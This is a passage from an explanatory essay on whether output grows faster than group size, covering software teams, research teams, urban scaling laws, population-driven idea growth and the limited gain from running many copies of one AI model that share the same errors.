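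The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose five core developers make 100 changes each a month, and 45 other people then join the project and contribute one small correction each. Membership has grown tenfold but output has grown by only 9 per cent, which gives an exponent of 0.04, even though nobody has become less productive.

*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), which examines how such biases affect the estimates, also describes a study in which output grew faster than membership, though less so in teams of more than ten people. Productivity in that study was higher when a few developers did most of the work and others contributed occasionally. An exponent above 1 may therefore be real for small projects. The case for such an exponent in teams of hundreds is weak, because it depends on how researchers define an active member and conflicts with the larger study by Scholtes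 and colleagues.

### Small and large research teams

The number of papers or patents is a poor measure of what a research team has achieved, because one discovery may matter more than a hundred routine results. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) compared the kind of work that teams of different sizes produced, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Their measure of disruption depends on how later authors cite a work. Its score rises when they cite it without the sources it built on, since it has in a sense replaced them, and falls when they cite it alongside those sources, since it then counts as developing existing ideas.

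Smaller teams produced more disruptive work on average, while larger teams more often developed recent, popular ideas and attracted attention sooner. Topic differences explained only a small part of this pattern. Most of it held when the same people moved between small and large teams, which makes it less likely that small teams simply attract more original researchers.

A paper with a longer reference list tends to get a lower disruption score, however original it is, because later papers have more chances to cite one of its sources. If large teams cite more, their reference lists explain part of the difference between their scores and those of small teams. A high disruption score also does not mean that a small team could have done a large team's work. Building a particle detector or sequencing thousands of genomes takes many people, even if the idea came from two or three.

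## Output per person in larger cities

Output per person seems to rise as cities grow, whereas in most teams it falls as the team grows. People in larger cities earn more and file more patents than people in smaller ones. This is the strongest apparent evidence that a population's output can grow faster than its size, with a scaling exponent b above 1.

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected data on cities in the United States, China and Europe. They treated a city as a labour market, meaning an urban core plus the districts from which many people commute. They then estimated b for total wages, patents, roads and other measures by fitting a straight line to the logarithms. The table gives some of their estimates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals and the change per person that each implies when population doubles:

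| Measure | Exponent b | Interval | Change per person, population doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 | +21% |
| New AIDS cases, US | 1.23 | 1.18–1.29 | +17% |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | 1.11–1.18 | +12% |
| Economic output, China | 1.15 | 1.06–1.23 | +11% |
| Economic output, Germany | 1.13 | 1.03–1.23 | +9% |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 | +9% |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | 0.99–1.01 | 0% |
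| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 0.74–0.92 | −11% |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | 0.74–0.81 | −15% |

Housing grows in proportion to population because everyone needs somewhere to live. Roads and petrol stations grow more slowly because people share them.

Researchers often quote 1.15 as the typical exponent for wealth and innovation. With that exponent, doubling a city's population raises output per person by 11 per cent (2⁰·¹⁵ ≈ 1.11). The popular figure of 15 per cent per doubling comes from misreading the exponent as a percentage. A city ten times larger would produce 41 per cent more per person, and one a hundred times larger about twice as much.

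Bettencourt and his co-authors also modeled the growth of a city that spends everything it produces on supporting its residents and adding new ones. If the exponent b is below 1, the city's population eventually levels off. If b is above 1, growth can accelerate until the population becomes infinite at a finite date. Resources would run out first, so they concluded that a city can avoid stagnation or collapse only through major innovations that arrive at ever shorter intervals. This conclusion depends on b staying above 1 at sizes no city has reached.

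### Deriving the exponent from social contacts

Bettencourt (2013), in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, tried to explain why the exponent should be a little above 1. Suppose N people live on land of area A. As they move around, each meets a number of others proportional to the population density, N/A. If an encounter is worth the same on average in every city, total output is

Y = G · N²/A

where G combines the value of an encounter with the amount of ground each person covers. If the land area stayed fixed, output would grow with N², like the number of pairs. If the area grew in proportion to population, density and output per person would stay the same. The exponent therefore depends on how much more crowded larger cities are.

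Bettencourt assumed that residents can afford to reach any part of their city. In a city with population N and area A, the cost of crossing it is proportional to its width, √A, and each person's income from encounters is proportional to the population density, N/A. If income just covers the cost, A is proportional to N^(2/3). Total output is then proportional to N²/A, or N^(4/3), so output per person would rise by 26 per cent with each doubling of population. Most measured exponents are lower than 4/3.

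The second version of the model assumes that people meet in streets and other shared spaces, which cover only part of the land. These spaces grow gradually as people arrive, and each person adds a length of street equal to the typical distance between neighbours, √(A/N). The total area of the network is therefore proportional to N × √(A/N) = √(AN), or N^(5/6). Replacing A with this area in the formula for output gives

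Y ∝ N²/N^(5/6) = N^(7/6)

The predicted exponent is about 1.17 for economic output and 5/6, or 0.83, for roads. Bettencourt measured 0.85 for roads in American cities, which fits. He measured 1.126, give or take 0.023, for those cities' output, so the prediction is slightly too high.

One short argument explains both results fairly well, but it relies on the assumption that output is proportional to encounters. It also doesn't imply that larger cities are more efficient, because in the model the energy lost in moving people and goods grows with the same exponent as output, so the ratio of the two doesn't change with city size.

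### Evidence from phone records

In *The scaling of human interactions with city size*, Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues (2012) tested whether people in larger cities have more contacts. They used 15 months of mobile phone records from Portugal and a month of mostly landline calls from the United Kingdom, and counted two people as contacts if each had called the other.

Across 140 Portuguese cities, the total number of contacts grew with population with an exponent of 1.12, or about 9 per cent more contacts per person each time population doubled. People in Lisbon had about twice as many contacts as people in Lixa, a town of 4,000. The increase was spread across most callers rather than concentrated among a few very sociable ones. The chance that two of a person's contacts also called each other was about 25 per cent in cities of all sizes, so people in Lisbon seem to belong to groups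 as close-knit as those in Lixa. In simulations, news spread through the network faster in larger cities.

The exponent is close to those for wages and output, as the theory requires. But the records came from one operator that served about a fifth of the population, and the researchers had to scale up its figures. For Portugal's nine larger urban zones, the type of boundary the 2007 study used in Europe, the exponent for contacts was only 1.05, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.11. The study also could not show that contacts raise output, because people with demanding, well-paid jobs may make more calls.

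### Totals and output per person

The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that using city-wide totals makes the pattern look much stronger than it is. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), he fitted the same kind of line to the economic output of 366 American metropolitan areas and got the same exponent, 1.12. Population accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in total output. But large cities produce more in total simply because more people work there, and Shalizi calculated that population would account for 94 per cent of the variation even if output per person were unrelated to city size.

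When he analysed output per person directly, population accounted for only 24 per cent of the variation. Using a city's population, he could predict its output per person to within about 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if he guessed the same figure for every city. San Jose produced $77,000 per person and McAllen, Texas, produced $15,000, a far larger gap than their difference in size would explain.

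A gain of 9 per cent per doubling can be real even if city size predicts output per person poorly, because the other differences between cities can be much larger. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, argued that figures per person mix a general effect of size with each city's local circumstances. Shalizi's finding that a curve on which output per person eventually levels off fitted the data slightly better than the power law is more damaging to the strong form of the claim. The American data therefore give little reason to expect the advantage to continue indefinitely.

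Shalizi also proposed a different explanation for the advantage. A surgeon needs years of training and many potential patients, so it makes sense to work in a large city that serves a whole region. Highly specialised and productive businesses gather in large cities for the same reason. After he accounted for the shares of output from information technology, finance, professional services and company management in 133 cities with complete data, the remaining exponent for output per person was −0.003, with a standard error of 0.028. That is compatible with a small effect of city size, but not with the original exponent of 0.12.

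A defender of urban scaling can reply that size attracts these industries, so removing their influence removes part of the effect of size. Shalizi thought it implausible that adding people to a city would automatically change its mix of industries. He also pointed out that New York can specialise as it does only because it belongs to a national and international division of labour. Part of its advantage depends on smaller places buying its services, so not every city can have the same advantage.

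### Boundaries and statistical models

The exponent also depends on how a city's boundaries are drawn. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013), Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways by varying the minimum population density, the share of residents who commute to the centre and the minimum settlement size. Total income grew almost exactly in proportion to population however they drew the boundaries. One plausible definition gave 535 cities and an exponent of 1.00 (interval 0.99 to 1.02).

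The exponent for patents was above 1 when the researchers included every city of more than 10,000 people, but it was 0.98 when they included only those of more than 50,000, with a wide interval of 0.84 to 1.13. Some cities with over 180,000 people had no recorded patents in the period studied, while Cambridge had far more than expected for its size.

England and Wales may be unusual because London is so dominant. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* suggests that London should perhaps be compared with other world cities. *Urban scaling in Europe* reports that the output of German cities matches the theory's prediction, and *Urban Scaling and Effects of Municipal Boundaries* (2022) gives an exponent of about 1.15 for the Netherlands. These results support an exponent above 1 in several countries, but they don't establish a universal law.

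Another problem is that the usual method of fitting a line gives a village as much weight as a metropolis. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, give the example of Brazil, where half the population lives in the 201 largest of 5,565 municipalities. The line mostly describes the thousands of smaller municipalities, where the other half lives.

Leitão and his co-authors fitted 15 datasets with five statistical models that made different assumptions about how much cities of the same size vary. For cinema attendance in Europe, the exponent was 1.46 under the usual assumption and 1.00 under another that fitted better. They judged that four datasets showed growth in proportion to population, four showed faster growth, three showed slower growth and four were inconclusive. American economic output grew faster than population in all five models, with an exponent between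 1.11 and 1.14. The analysis did not establish this for patents in the UK or in a wider group of rich countries, so the evidence for innovation is weaker than the 2007 figure of 1.27 suggests.

### Who moves to large cities

Productive people may choose to live in large cities, so even a reliable exponent does not show that a large city makes its residents more productive. Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström (2019), in *Urban scaling and the regional divide*, used Swedish population registers to separate these two explanations. Between 1990 and 2012, people who left smaller places for larger ones had on average 1.78 more years of education than those who stayed, and scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on tests of cognitive ability.

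The researchers then studied the wages of 1.29 million Swedish-born men in 73 labour markets. Total wages grew with population with an exponent of 1.082, or about 6 per cent more per person for each doubling of population. Higher employment and higher pay each contributed to the increase. After the researchers accounted for education, experience, cognitive ability and whether a man had a creative job, the exponent fell to 1.028.

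That estimate might be too low, since working alongside other skilled people could be a benefit of large cities. Keuschnigg and his co-authors also followed men who moved to larger labour markets, and compared their wages with an estimate of what they would have earned at home. Ten years after the move, those who moved to Stockholm earned about 37 per cent more. Across many pairs of origins and destinations, the gain grew with the difference in population, at an exponent of 0.050.

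Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute between 34 and 61 per cent of the wage effect to interaction in larger cities, and the rest to who lives there. That leaves a wage gain of about 2 to 3.5 per cent per person for each doubling of a city's population. Following the same people before and after they move gives much better evidence than comparing cities, but some of the gain may come from access to better jobs rather than learning or exchanging ideas.

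### What happens when one city grows

*The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) describes the idea that cities are, in a specific sense, self-similar, so that a small city will come to resemble a large one as it grows. But an exponent measured across many cities in one year does not necessarily describe how any one of them changes over time.

Comparing cities of different sizes in a single year doesn't necessarily show how each city grows. Suppose a town of 100,000 people covers 50 square kilometres and a city of a million covers 250. Land area then scales with population to the power of about 0.70. Cities could be becoming denser as they grow, or each could have always expanded in proportion to its population, with the larger one denser from the start. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found something like the second pattern in 19 cities.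 Comparing them in a single year gave an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7, but individual cities expanded roughly in proportion to their populations, sometimes with a change in density along the way.

This matters for Bettencourt's derivation, which needs larger cities to be denser. If A grows in proportion to N, so does the area of the street network, and the formula gives b = 1. His theory offers a possible explanation, because it predicts that cities spread out over time as transport gets cheaper and the economy grows. These changes could hide the effect of population on density, but they also make that effect hard to test in any one city.

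For wages, by contrast, the exponent is higher over time than across cities. Marquis and Barthelemy report an exponent of 1.13 across 363 American cities in 2006, but an average of about 4 to 5 for individual cities over time. City size is unlikely to explain most of the higher figure. If a city's population grows by 1 per cent in a year when average pay rises by 4 per cent everywhere, its exponent will be about 5 even if the new residents have no effect on anyone's productivity. Bettencourt and others have similarly pointed out that exponents over time can become very large when the quantity measured has a strong trend of its own.

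Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, tried to remove such trends from Swedish wages. For pay per person, where any exponent above 0 means a gain from size, the results were:

| Comparison | Exponent for pay per person |
|---|---|
| Between cities in 2012 | 0.039 |
| Within cities, 1990–2012 | 0.819 |
| Within cities, after accounting for national output and education | 0.191 |
| Within cities, after accounting for workers' individual careers | 0.094 |

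The last figure implies about 7 per cent more pay for each doubling, compared with 3 per cent between cities. This is some evidence that growth itself helps, but the number of men in the study rose steadily in every city over the 22 years, so any improvement in that time that the controls missed would look like an effect of size. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* also reports steeper growth within cities than between them in Brazil, although under certain restrictions the average within cities was compatible with the figure between them.

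### Crime, disease and congestion

Even if larger cities cause the extra output, the pattern is not specific to intelligence. The 2007 exponents for serious crime and new AIDS cases are as high as those for economic output, and divorces in Sweden grew with an exponent of 1.15. Bettencourt's model allows for this by giving some encounters a negative value. Most of these exponents are consistent with people interacting more in larger cities, but interaction can spread infections as well as ideas. Not every disease figure fits this pattern. Leitão and colleagues found that AIDS deaths in Brazil grew more slowly than population.

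Higher pay also overstates how much better off residents are. Bettencourt and his co-authors noted in 2007 that housing costs rise with city size about as much as average wealth does. Other drawbacks may rise faster. *Superlinear cities, finite limits* (2026) compares an exponent of about 1.16 for the economic output of Chinese cities with one of about 1.30 for long commutes, so a city ten times larger has about 38 per cent more long commutes for each unit of output. Commutes and output are measured in different units, so the comparison cannot identify the best size for a city. But if total drawbacks grow faster than total benefits, then beyond some size another resident adds more drawbacks than benefits, even while output per person is still rising.

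## Population, researchers and the growth of ideas

Comparing cities misses one advantage of a large population because inventions spread from one city to another. A better battery invented in a large city is soon available in small ones and works just as well there, so the gain doesn't appear as a difference between them. Economists who study long-run growth therefore look at whole populations that share ideas, which today means most of the world.

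### Why ideas can give increasing returns

The economist Paul Romer built his 1990 theory of growth on the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example that equipping a million office workers takes a million computers, but someone only has to write the spreadsheet program once.

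Suppose a country doubles its workers, machines and factories. It should produce twice as much with its existing designs. If the extra people also invent better designs, output will more than double, so the scaling exponent b for total output is above 1. This is the best theoretical case for the strong form of the claim about group size, because the gain comes from a property of ideas and doesn't require anyone to work better in a larger group.

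The argument concerns the total population that shares ideas, so it does not predict that large countries will be richer than small ones. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was richer, because it had the skills and institutions to use technology from elsewhere.

### Kremer's long history of population

Kremer's basic model combines two assumptions. First, each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, N. Second, following Thomas Malthus, better technology leads to more people until income per person falls back to its old level. The growth rate of population is then proportional to that of technology, and therefore to population itself:

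growth rate of N = k · N

where k is a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same and every doubling takes equally long. In Kremer's model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A population that starts out growing by 0.1 per cent a year doubles in 500 years, doubles again in 250, then in 125, and becomes infinite after 1,000 years.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to historical data and calculated, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth has slowed since the 1960s. In Kremer's fuller model, people have fewer children once their incomes rise far enough, so population growth slows and population never becomes infinite.

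The table gives some of his population estimates. Each growth rate is the yearly average up to the next date in his series. If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant:

| Date | Population, millions | Growth per year | Growth per year, per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
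| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 0.4% |

From AD 1 to 1980, population grew 26-fold, while the values in the last column varied only by a factor of about two. The fit is worse if the table includes bad periods such as the fourteenth century, when the Black Death reduced world population. Across all 37 periods in his data, Kremer found that each extra billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about half a percentage point higher.

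Estimates of the world's prehistoric population differ enormously. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source gives 7 million people and another source he used gives 86.5 million. Kremer replied that random errors should hide the link between larger populations and faster growth, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows it look too fast. He also found the link in three other sets of estimates. Later work on the acceleration of the world economy is not always an independent check. For example, the world output series that Hanson (2000) analysed uses many of the same population figures.

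Causation is harder to establish than the pattern. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tests the Malthusian theory that better technology made pre-industrial populations larger but not much richer. If the theory is right, anything that made technology advance faster would also have made population grow faster. For example, each invention might have made the next one easier, regardless of the number of inventors. Kremer considered and rejected this alternative because it would imply an eightfold rise in the growth rate of technology since the Second World War, which did not happen. His argument assumes that the same equation describes both the Stone Age and the twentieth century.

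### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's other test avoids part of this problem. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by the hunter-gatherers of Australia and then Tasmania. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that five regions would fall in order of size by chance only once in 120 times. He also set his model to match the Old World and used it to predict population density elsewhere:

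| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The model matches the Old World only if each person contributes about six times as much to growth as the world population series implies. Kremer thought an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC might partly explain both errors.

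The odds of 1 in 120 also overstate the evidence, because they are correct only if nothing else about a region depends on its size. A larger landmass has more species that people might domesticate and more kinds of climate, so it could have advanced faster even with the same number of inventors. The comparison is still evidence against theories in which technology advances at the same rate everywhere, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the number of people. Unlike Henrich's threshold model, the basic model also doesn't allow a population to lose technology.

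### The ideas equation

Kremer's basic model assumes that twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast, however advanced it already is. Economists now usually allow for other possibilities with a more general equation, which Jones introduced in the 1990s:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology, often measured by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital (its total factor productivity).
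- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time, such as a year.
- S is the number of researchers, or some other measure of research effort.
- θ is a constant that reflects how productive research is in general.
- λ, the parallelisation exponent, is the power to which simultaneous research effort is raised.
- φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more.

If two laboratories race to develop the same vaccine, the second to finish may add very little. Such duplication makes λ less than 1. If researchers benefit from talking to one another or from specialising, λ could exceed 1. For research at a given moment, λ is the scaling exponent b, with researchers as the members and discoveries as the output. A tenfold increase in researchers immediately multiplies the rate of discovery by 3.2 if λ is 0.5, by 5.6 if it is 0.75 and by 10 if it is 1.

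When φ is above 0, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as the microscope did for biology. When it is below 0, they make later ones harder, perhaps because people found the easy ones first. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is 1, as in Romer's theory, A disappears from the right-hand side and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate forever. For any φ below 1, growth slows as A rises unless the number of researchers keeps increasing. Economists usually mean this when they say that ideas are getting harder to find. It can be true even when φ is above 0 and each researcher adds more to technology every year, because the same percentage improvement requires a larger addition as technology advances.

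Extra researchers therefore speed up growth only for a time. Suppose λ is 1 and 1−φ is 3, which is Jones's estimate for the American economy, and the number of researchers permanently becomes ten times what it would have been. Technology at first grows ten times as fast. But improvements become harder as A rises, and growth returns to its old rate once A³ is ten times what it would have been, which means A is 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times what it would have been.

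The same calculation gives a scaling exponent, b, for the whole economy. If output per person is proportional to A and the share of people doing research stays the same, long-run total output is proportional to N × N^(λ/(1−φ)). With these values, b is 4/3, and a world with twice as many people would eventually produce 26 per cent more per person. The calculation leaves out natural resources, which more people would have to share.

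### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether φ is 1 by dividing the growth rate of technology by research effort. If it is, and λ is also 1, this ratio should stay constant. It fell almost everywhere they looked. The table combines some of their results, including figures from Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay critical of their conclusion, with the values of 1−φ that Jones gives:

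| Case | Increase in research effort | Growth over the same period | 1−φ, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | about 20 times | slightly slower | about 3 |
| Density of computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18 times | steady at about 35% a year | 0.2 |
| Yields of major US crops, 1969–2009 | 6 to 24 times | steady at about 1.5% a year | 6 to 7 for corn and soybeans |

Chips are the most famous case because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 7 per cent a year.

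Yet chips have the lowest value of 1−φ in the table. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, a roughly two-million-fold increase, and each doubling required only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. For the whole economy, each doubling of technology requires about eight times as many. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because chips improved so quickly, and a field with such a low value of 1−φ can gain far more from extra researchers. Under the same equation, a permanent tenfold increase in researchers would eventually make chips 100,000 times denser than they would otherwise be, if physics allowed it.

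### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues inferred the production of ideas from growth, so anything that stops good ideas from raising productivity looks like a shortage of ideas. The Asterisk essay gives the hypothetical example of plant breeders who develop better seeds that farmers never buy, perhaps because the farmers haven't heard of them or think they're risky. Yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

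Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore counted ideas more directly, by linking patents to data on all American firms with employees. Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017, as did breakthrough patents per dollar. When a firm increased its research spending by 10 per cent, its patents rose by about 2.5 per cent at the start of the period and about 4.7 per cent at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken, but firms grew more slowly for other reasons.

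This is good evidence that research inside firms has not become much less effective at producing patents, but it doesn't show that φ is 1. If researchers produce the same number of patents per dollar while the stock of ideas grows, a given amount of research adds a smaller percentage to that stock each year, so steady percentage growth still requires more research. Rising patents per dollar suggest that φ is above 0, but patents per dollar would have to rise as fast as the stock of ideas to match Romer's theory. Patents also cover only some ideas, and the rules for granting them change. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that some of the slower growth might come from firms learning less from one another's ideas, which their measure of a firm's own patents would miss.

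Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found a similar pattern in firms' own returns: the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing roughly doubled between the 1970s and the 2010s. They argue that if research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, as Bloom and colleagues found for firms, managers would have noticed and cut their budgets. Instead, spending grew. But a firm can have reason to spend more on research even as ideas get harder to find, because a larger market makes each successful idea more profitable.

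Ando and colleagues' own explanation is that research has become better at making rivals' products obsolete. If a phone maker's new model ruins a rival's sales, the phone maker earns a high return, but customers gain only the improvement over the rival's phone. Individual firms can therefore earn high returns while the economy as a whole grows slowly.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues measure the number of "effective researchers" as research spending adjusted for researchers' wages. This is not a headcount, because the spending also pays for equipment and materials, as an OECD chapter on technological progress explains. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022) separated the contribution of research equipment from that of researchers in the United States from 1968 to 2019, and found that the productivity of research labour rose by about 1 per cent a year. They also found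 that equipment and researchers complement each other, so adding researchers without adding equipment may add little.

The average researcher may have changed too. Fort and colleagues describe work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that expanding research draws in people who are less suited to it. Output per researcher then falls even if ideas are no harder to find, but only while the share of people in research is rising.

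Technology is also hard to measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare two estimates of total factor productivity in China after 1978. One shows growth of 3.6 per cent a year and the other almost none, mainly because they use different figures for China's economic output. They also note that researchers have to decide whose work to count in S. For a chess program, S could be the few people improving the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the smaller group often grows much faster.

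These objections make the size of the decline uncertain, especially for the whole economy. They explain less of the decline for computer chips, where technology is measured by a physical quantity and research effort has grown by a very large amount.

### Separating λ from φ

Output per researcher can fall because researchers duplicate each other's work or because earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. Duplication depends on how many people are working at the same time, so it would ease at once if some of them stopped, but the easy ideas would still be used up.

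To measure λ, an economist would ideally change the number of researchers suddenly and see how much the rate of discovery changed before technology had time to advance. In most historical data, research effort and technology instead rise together fairly smoothly. When technology grows at a steady rate, the equation requires that

λ × growth rate of S = (1−φ) × growth rate of A

If research effort grows by 3 per cent a year and technology by 1 per cent, then 1−φ must be three times λ, but any pair of values with that ratio fits equally well. The table shows three such pairs and what each predicts for a permanent tenfold increase in researchers:

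| λ | φ | Discovery speeds up at once by | Years until half the extra growth has gone | Long-run gain in technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 10 times | 3 | 2.2 times |
| 0.75 | −1.25 | 5.6 times | 7 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.2 times | 18 | 2.2 times |

(The fourth column uses Jones's formula and assumes that technology normally grows by 1 per cent a year.) The long-run gain is the same in every row, so separating λ from φ matters only for shorter-term effects, such as those of a sudden expansion of research. This includes an expansion that uses AI researchers, whose λ might differ from that of people. For example, 1,000 researchers working for ten years will discover about three times as much as 10,000 working for one year if λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.

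Even the ratio is often uncertain. Erdil and colleagues report that, in many datasets, no measure of research effort fits significantly better than assuming that λ is 0, which would mean that research effort has no effect. The data are too few and too noisy to show how much researchers contribute, so this result is not evidence that they contribute nothing. Erdil and colleagues also cite two reviews that pool many earlier estimates. One, by Sequeira and Neves, found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, which suggests that λ is well below 1. The other found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas.

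Kremer had the same difficulty, since many pairs of λ and φ would produce his population curve. To choose between them, he assumed that modern technology grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, and got λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4. With those values, a tenfold increase in population would eventually raise technology 100-fold, compared with 2.2-fold using Jones's estimate. This calibration attributes all modern technological growth to rising population. But research effort has grown much faster than population, because a larger share of people now do research, so the calibration probably greatly overstates the effect of population.

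### Numbers and ability

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the 1950s. In Jones's rough accounting, 0.3 of those 2 percentage points came from population growth, 0.7 from a rising share of people in research, 0.5 from education, 0.3 from better use of people's talents as discrimination declined, and 0.2 from a rising share of people in work. The division between population and research share relies on an assumed value of one third for λ/(1−φ), so it is only approximate. In his model, population growth is the only one of these sources that can continue indefinitely, because time in school cannot exceed a lifetime and the share of people in research cannot exceed 100 per cent.

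Garett Jones, a different economist, argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average score on intelligence tests matters much more for its prosperity than a person's own score matters for his or her income, because people benefit from having capable neighbours. According to Jones, people with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate more readily and make fewer of the mistakes that can ruin a whole team's work. His argument is about average ability rather than population size, so it gives no reason to expect a country of 100 million to do better than one of 1 million with the same average. The international data behind it are weak because, for many poor countries, the most widely used averages come from small, unrepresentative samples, and for some they are guesses based on neighbouring countries. Better schooling, nutrition and health raise test scores, so a correlation between scores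 and income could arise largely because richer countries can afford all three.

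## Why copies of one AI model add less than their number

A country needs decades to raise its population or its average ability, but an engineer can start a thousand copies of an AI model in minutes. The copies run on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, so they share the same knowledge and misconceptions.

### Same weights, same mistakes

Copies of a language model don't always give the same answer, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Two copies working separately on one question are like two rolls of the same loaded die. Their answers don't affect each other, but they are biased in the same direction, which varies with the question.

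Suppose copies of a model vote on the answers to physics problems. On 60 per cent of the problems, each copy gets the right number 95 per cent of the time. On the other 40 per cent, a shared misconception leads each copy to the same wrong number 95 per cent of the time, and each is right only 5 per cent of the time. One copy is right 59 per cent of the time overall. Even a thousand copies voting together are right only 60 per cent of the time, because a shared misconception limits a vote just as misleading evidence does. The error correlation ρ between copies is about 0.8, which limits the effective group size, N_eff, to about 1.2 however many copies vote.

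### A Ringelmann law for language models

The usual formula for N_eff treats ρ as fixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, allowed it to change with the number of agents, N:

ρ = c · N^(−γ)

Here c sets the level of correlation and γ is how quickly it falls as the team grows. Putting this into the formula gives

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−γ))

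If γ is 0, N_eff has a fixed ceiling of 1/c. If γ is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, but only in proportion to N^γ. If γ is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N. The table shows one example of each, with c = 0.5:

| γ | N_eff of 30 agents | N_eff of 1,000 agents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | stops at 2 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 11 | 16 times the agents to double N_eff |
| 1 | 20 | 667 | proportional |

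The law is named after Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, but only the shape of the curve is similar, because the agents' losses come from repeating one another.

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the curve to 44 combinations of model, test and form of communication, with teams of up to 30 agents. Most teams were copies of a single small open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice, and the most common final answer became the team's answer. In the debate condition, agents saw their teammates' answers and reasons. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer, presented as if a teammate had written it. In the noise condition, agents saw responses to other questions, presented as if they came from teammates.

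These are the results for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Test | N_eff, debate | N_eff, self-correction | N_eff, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Hard arithmetic problems | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

When the copies debated, γ was close to 0 on all three tests, so N_eff had a fixed upper limit. When they did arithmetic without seeing teammates' answers, γ was about 0.25 and N_eff kept growing slowly as copies were added.

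The figures in the table measure how varied the answers were. A team split evenly between two answers scores 2, and a unanimous team scores 1, even if it is right. The figure of about 6 for arithmetic is misleading because an arithmetic problem has endless wrong answers, so ten agents who make ten different mistakes count as ten sources of information although none of them helps. When the researchers measured whether agents were right and wrong on the same problems, the correlation was about 0.7 without peer influence and 0.91 with debate. By that measure, thirty agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones without peer influence and about 1.1 with debate, and N_eff had a fixed ceiling in every condition.

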